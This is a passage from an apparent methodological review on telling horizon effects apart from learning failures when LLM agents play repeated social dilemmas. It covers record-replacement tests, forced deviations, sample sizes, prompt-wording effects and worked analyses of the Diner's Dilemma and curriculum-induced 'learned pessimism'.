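If old defections are keeping agents from cooperating, removing them from the record should increase cooperation, even with the same number of rounds left. A pure horizon effect should remain after the change. *The Memory Curse* ran a test of this kind by replacing most of a long record with invented cooperation.

The invented record should match how the partner will actually behave. Otherwise, an agent may seem to have failed to learn when it has drawn the right conclusion from false evidence. A second control is a record of equal length with no clear pattern, because a cooperative record may encourage cooperation by itself.

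If an agent plays the same way without any record, it was not learning from the record. For an agent that learns through its weights, the equivalent test is to reset its table of estimates, or to pair it with a new partner and see what it carries over.

### Step 6: give the agents longer

If a run stopped too early, play will keep changing when the match or the training continues. One check is to double the length and compare the last quarter of the original run with the last quarter of the longer one. If they differ by more than runs with the same settings usually do, the agents were still learning when the original run ended. In the market games of *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, agents that knew they would play many rounds changed their output very slowly and explored cautiously, so a short run would have shown little about how they would eventually play.

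No general result establishes how many rounds agents need to learn. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents will eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in an endless game if they update their beliefs about each other and their replies become nearly optimal, but the theorem doesn't specify how many rounds this takes. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so agents can satisfy the theorem without ever cooperating.

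If more time changes nothing, changing how the agent decides may show why it fails. Kang proves that agents that only predict their partner's next move and respond to it end up near an equilibrium of the single round. In the prisoner's dilemma that means mutual defection, however well they predict. Kang then ran one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, with its ordinary way of deciding, with this one-step rule, and with a rule that also accounts for how the rest of the match might go. The simulations fit the prediction that agents need the third rule to sustain cooperation. If an agent defects under the one-step rule but cooperates when it plans ahead, it can predict its partner well enough and defects only because the one-step rule ignores the later effects of its own move.

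### Step 7: force a deviation

The experimenter can settle the case from the first section, in which A and B have defected on each other for fifty rounds, by forcing A to cooperate for two rounds. If B always defects, B's play doesn't change, and A was right to defect. If B plays tit-for-tat, it starts to cooperate in the second of those rounds. In that case, if A keeps cooperating when it regains control, it had only lacked the experience, but if it goes back to defecting, it has ignored a better reply that it has just seen work.

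If the agents already cooperate, the experimenter forces one to defect instead. Partners that deter each other from defecting should retaliate, as the pricing algorithms did after a forced price cut, while unconditional cooperators should keep cooperating.

Some games make this test impossible. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, two agents choose each period between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks, so neither can retaliate, forgive or learn from an attack within the game. Such a design can measure how long peace lasts, but not whether the threat of punishment maintains it.

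### How many matches are enough?

The rounds of a match depend on one another, so the match is the unit to count. The 1,000 decisions in each of Shi and colleagues' conditions come from only 20 matches, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* also ran 20 games for each model and treatment. Twenty matches are enough to detect a change from almost no cooperation to almost complete cooperation, but not a much smaller one. If 10 of 20 matches end in cooperation, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If none do, it could still be about 14%.

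Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate that two models must play at least 356 games to detect a modest difference in strength from their win rate, such as one model having a 57% chance of winning. They ran 10 to 18 games per pairing, so they had to pool results across pairings.

Averages can also hide differences between matches. Ten matches of full cooperation and ten of full defection give a cooperation rate of 50%, and so do twenty matches in which everyone cooperates half the time. The first pattern suggests that something early in each match determined how the rest went. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, for instance, the agents' behaviour depended on their random first action. Experimenters should therefore publish the result of each match and start some matches from different opening moves.

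### Did the agents understand the rules?

Before a match, an experimenter can ask each agent for the payoffs of every combination of moves, whether another round may follow, and which move earns more in the current round. An agent that answers wrongly has not understood the game, so its play is weak evidence about learning or horizons. If it answers correctly but then plays a worse move, the cause is something other than misunderstanding the game.

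Correct answers under one wording may not carry over to another. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested three descriptions of a bluffing game in which players claim to hold a higher number than they do. When it held a low number, GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8% of rounds under the original description and in 65% to 67% under the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in about 59% of such rounds under all three. Part of the difference in GPT-4o-mini's rates may come from the original prompt's use of the word "bluff" and its worked example of bluffing.

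Technical faults can even look like strategic skill. Teo had models play a game in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players would all guess 0, and people guess about 37 on average. A small model guessed about 0.9, which suggests very deep reasoning. But Teo had compressed the model to save memory, and with milder compression the same model guessed about 44.5.

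### An audit that corrected itself

Pechon-Elkins and Chun's own study shows how easily these errors combine. In the first version, from March 2026, they wrongly judged the models as if they knew which round was last. That version described prisoner's dilemma matches of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds, in which the players knew the upper limit.

In fact, every match ran for exactly 15 rounds, and no prompt mentioned a limit. Step 1 would have exposed the error because it starts from the exact words the players saw. The corrected version withdraws the comparison and reports the cooperation only as observed behaviour.

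A second error in the transcripts had produced a false horizon effect. The software limited each model to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per reply, including its hidden reasoning. Kimi K2, a reasoning model, often used them all before giving an answer, and the software recorded each blank reply as a defection, which happened in 1,498 of its 1,920 moves. In the recorded data, average cooperation across all the models fell to 76% as matches went on, much as it might if agents expected the match to end soon. Among genuine replies, it was 94.5% in the first two rounds and 89.5% in the last five.

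The first version credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing". Excluding the blank replies does not remove any retaliation they provoked, so some of the remaining defections may be responses to defections that no model chose.

### From pattern to diagnosis

No single step is decisive, but together they narrow the possibilities considerably.

| What the tests show | Most likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
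| An agent averages well below P, whatever it hears about the end, and keeps cooperating with always-defect | Learning failure |
| The same, and its play does not change when the record disappears | Fixed disposition |
| Agents cooperate at a high continuation probability and defect at a low one, or defect a fixed distance from a known end | Horizon effect |
| Play changes when the prompt mentions an ending, but not with the chance of that ending | Reaction to wording |
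| Play is still moving in the last rounds, and a longer run gives a different result | Early stopping |
| An agent cooperates with tit-for-tat but defects on its actual partner, which ignores forced cooperation | Correct learning |
| An agent defects on tit-for-tat at a high continuation probability, and goes back to defecting after forced cooperation has paid off | Learning failure, probably from one-step reasoning |
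| Replacing old defections restores cooperation, with the horizon unchanged | Learning failure caused by the record |
| Identical runs end in either full cooperation or full defection | Early accidents, so more matches are needed |
| The defections are mostly blank or unreadable replies | Measurement error |

### The Diner's Dilemma, party by party

Shi and colleagues' restaurant game needs a separate diagnosis for each party. The lone Llama agent is the simplest case. A diner who always orders the expensive dish earns at least 2.00 a round, whatever the others order. Llama averaged far less among both GPT and Claude agents, so it fails the quick check in step 1.

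Llama might have been testing whether the others would reciprocate. Each cheap order left it 3.8 worse off, and moving the whole table from expensive to cheap dishes would have left it 1 better off per round. It would have taken four rounds of full cooperation to make up for one test. Llama placed three to five cheap orders a match, and a longer match would not have justified them, because the others were not going to reciprocate.

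Llama's trust scores suggest that it had noticed its partners were unreliable. On a scale where 1 means that an agent "will definitely defect/lie", it gave the GPT agents an average of 1.21 over the first five rounds. When all five agents were Llama, they gave one another even lower scores, averaging 1.07, but still ordered the cheap dish nearly every time. When Llama played among Claude agents, its trust scores rose from 2.08 in the first half of the match to 3.27 in the second, probably because Claude was mostly honest about ordering the expensive dish.

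Llama's cheap orders therefore don't seem to depend on trust, which points to a fixed disposition more than to a failure to recognise defectors. The group in which two Llama agents came out ahead does not fit this diagnosis, unless its figures are listed under the wrong model. Seating one Llama agent with four scripted diners who always order the expensive dish would test the diagnosis. The prompt should include a full record of orders and earnings, because the original agents carried only trust notes from round to round. If Llama then stopped ordering the cheap dish, it had lacked information or time. If it kept ordering the cheap dish for 50 rounds, that would be strong evidence of a fixed disposition.

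The GPT and Claude agents that profited were responding well to Llama. Each gained 3.8 by ordering the expensive dish, whereas an extra cheap order from Llama was worth only 1.2 to each of them, so even perfect reciprocation by Llama alone could not have made up for ordering the cheap dish. A diner gains from cooperating only if it leads all four others to cooperate too, which would be worth 4.8. Whether the exploiters could gain from cooperating therefore also depended on how they would respond to one another.

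It is still unclear which of the two explains the results, even in groups without a Llama agent. Agents in all-GPT, all-Claude and mixed GPT-Claude groups earned about 2.00 each when they could have earned 3.00. Ordering the expensive dish in round one was a reasonable reply to a prompt that mentioned no later rounds. From round two, cooperation made sense only if the agents thought the chance of another round was at least 0.79. They may have thought it was lower, expected the others to defect whatever happened, or never considered the effect of their own orders. Ten rounds may also have been too few for them to learn to cooperate.

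Claude's slow rise in contributions in the Public Goods game shows that it could move towards cooperation under the same protocol. But it risked much less there by testing whether the others would cooperate, since contributing one token lowered its payoff by only 0.7, while full cooperation would have raised it by 2.5 a round. The threshold was also lower, at 0.58. A belief about the horizon and a reluctance to take a large risk therefore explain Claude's different play in the two games equally well.

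An experiment could tell a failure to learn from an effect of the horizon by having a single GPT or Claude agent play with four scripted diners, who all order the cheap dish in round one and then copy the agent's previous order. The prompt would show every past order and payoff, and would state a continuation probability of 0.95 in half the matches and 0.5 in the other half. The table gives the agent's expected total.

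| Continuation probability | Always orders cheap | Always orders expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 44.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8.8 |

If the agent orders the cheap dish when the continuation probability is 0.95 and the expensive one when it is 0.5, it responds to the horizon, and the original result probably came from prompts that gave no reason to expect a long match. If it still orders the expensive dish at 0.95 after many rounds, it has failed to learn. The same agents should then play with copies of themselves at 0.95. If they cooperate with the scripted diners but settle into mutual defection with their copies, the group is stuck in a poor equilibrium, where each agent is making the best reply to partners that defect.

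### A lesson from short games

A horizon effect in one game can lead to a learning failure in the next. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four language models play a ten-round public goods game whose length was announced. After each round, players could spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent took three from the target. Some groups first played a curriculum of shorter games. After each of these games, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson from the record of play, and the researchers added it to the players' prompts.

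Groups that went straight to the final game earned an average of 211.7 tokens per player. Groups that completed the full curriculum earned 153.6, or 27.4% less.

The curriculum began with a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In one example, the players cooperated at first and defected in the last round, an ordinary horizon effect. In the resulting lesson, future players were advised either to cooperate unconditionally or to defect from round one. Defecting from the start was poor advice even for that game, because two players who both did so would earn 3 points each, compared with 7 each for two who cooperated until the last round. In the lesson from the next game, a three-round dilemma for four players, early defection was described as the dominant strategy.

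Both lessons were explicitly drawn from very short games, but agents applied them to the ten-round game anyway. One agent, based on DeepSeek-V3, cited the four-player dilemma to justify defecting from the first round. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62% of the reasoning they examined from groups with the full curriculum.

They then ran what amounts to step 5, in which other groups played the same sequence of games but received bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully. These groups earned 251.1 tokens per player, and pessimism appeared in less than 5% of their reasoning. The final game had ten announced rounds in every condition, so the content of the lessons can explain the difference but the horizon cannot.

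But pessimism about contributions does not explain the whole loss. Each player received 20 tokens a round, so a group that contributed nothing and punished nobody would have earned 200 each, which is also the outcome backward induction gives when players know which round is last. Contributions can only raise the group's average, so earnings of 153.6 mean that punishment destroyed at least 46.4 tokens per player. Each token spent on punishment removes four in total, so the average player spent at least 11.6 tokens on it. One agent that had previously played only a shorter public goods game punished the lowest contributor because a lesson had stressed immediate punishment, although that player had given 10 tokens and the others 12 to 15.

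The headline figure for the loss is also uncertain. With about 30 groups per condition, the gap between the full curriculum and no curriculum is nearly seven times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But what appears to be the same game with no curriculum averaged only 184.4 in a separate set of matches, and against that baseline the loss would be about 17%. The paper also lists a cooperation rate of 0.0% for the groups with bland advice, although they must have contributed at least 8.5 tokens a round on average to earn 251.1.

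Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that a curriculum starting with games in which cooperation succeeds might have had the opposite effect. They did not vary the length of the final game. Giving agents the same lessons before final games of 3, 10 and 30 rounds would show whether agents that have learned to expect defection take the horizon into account.
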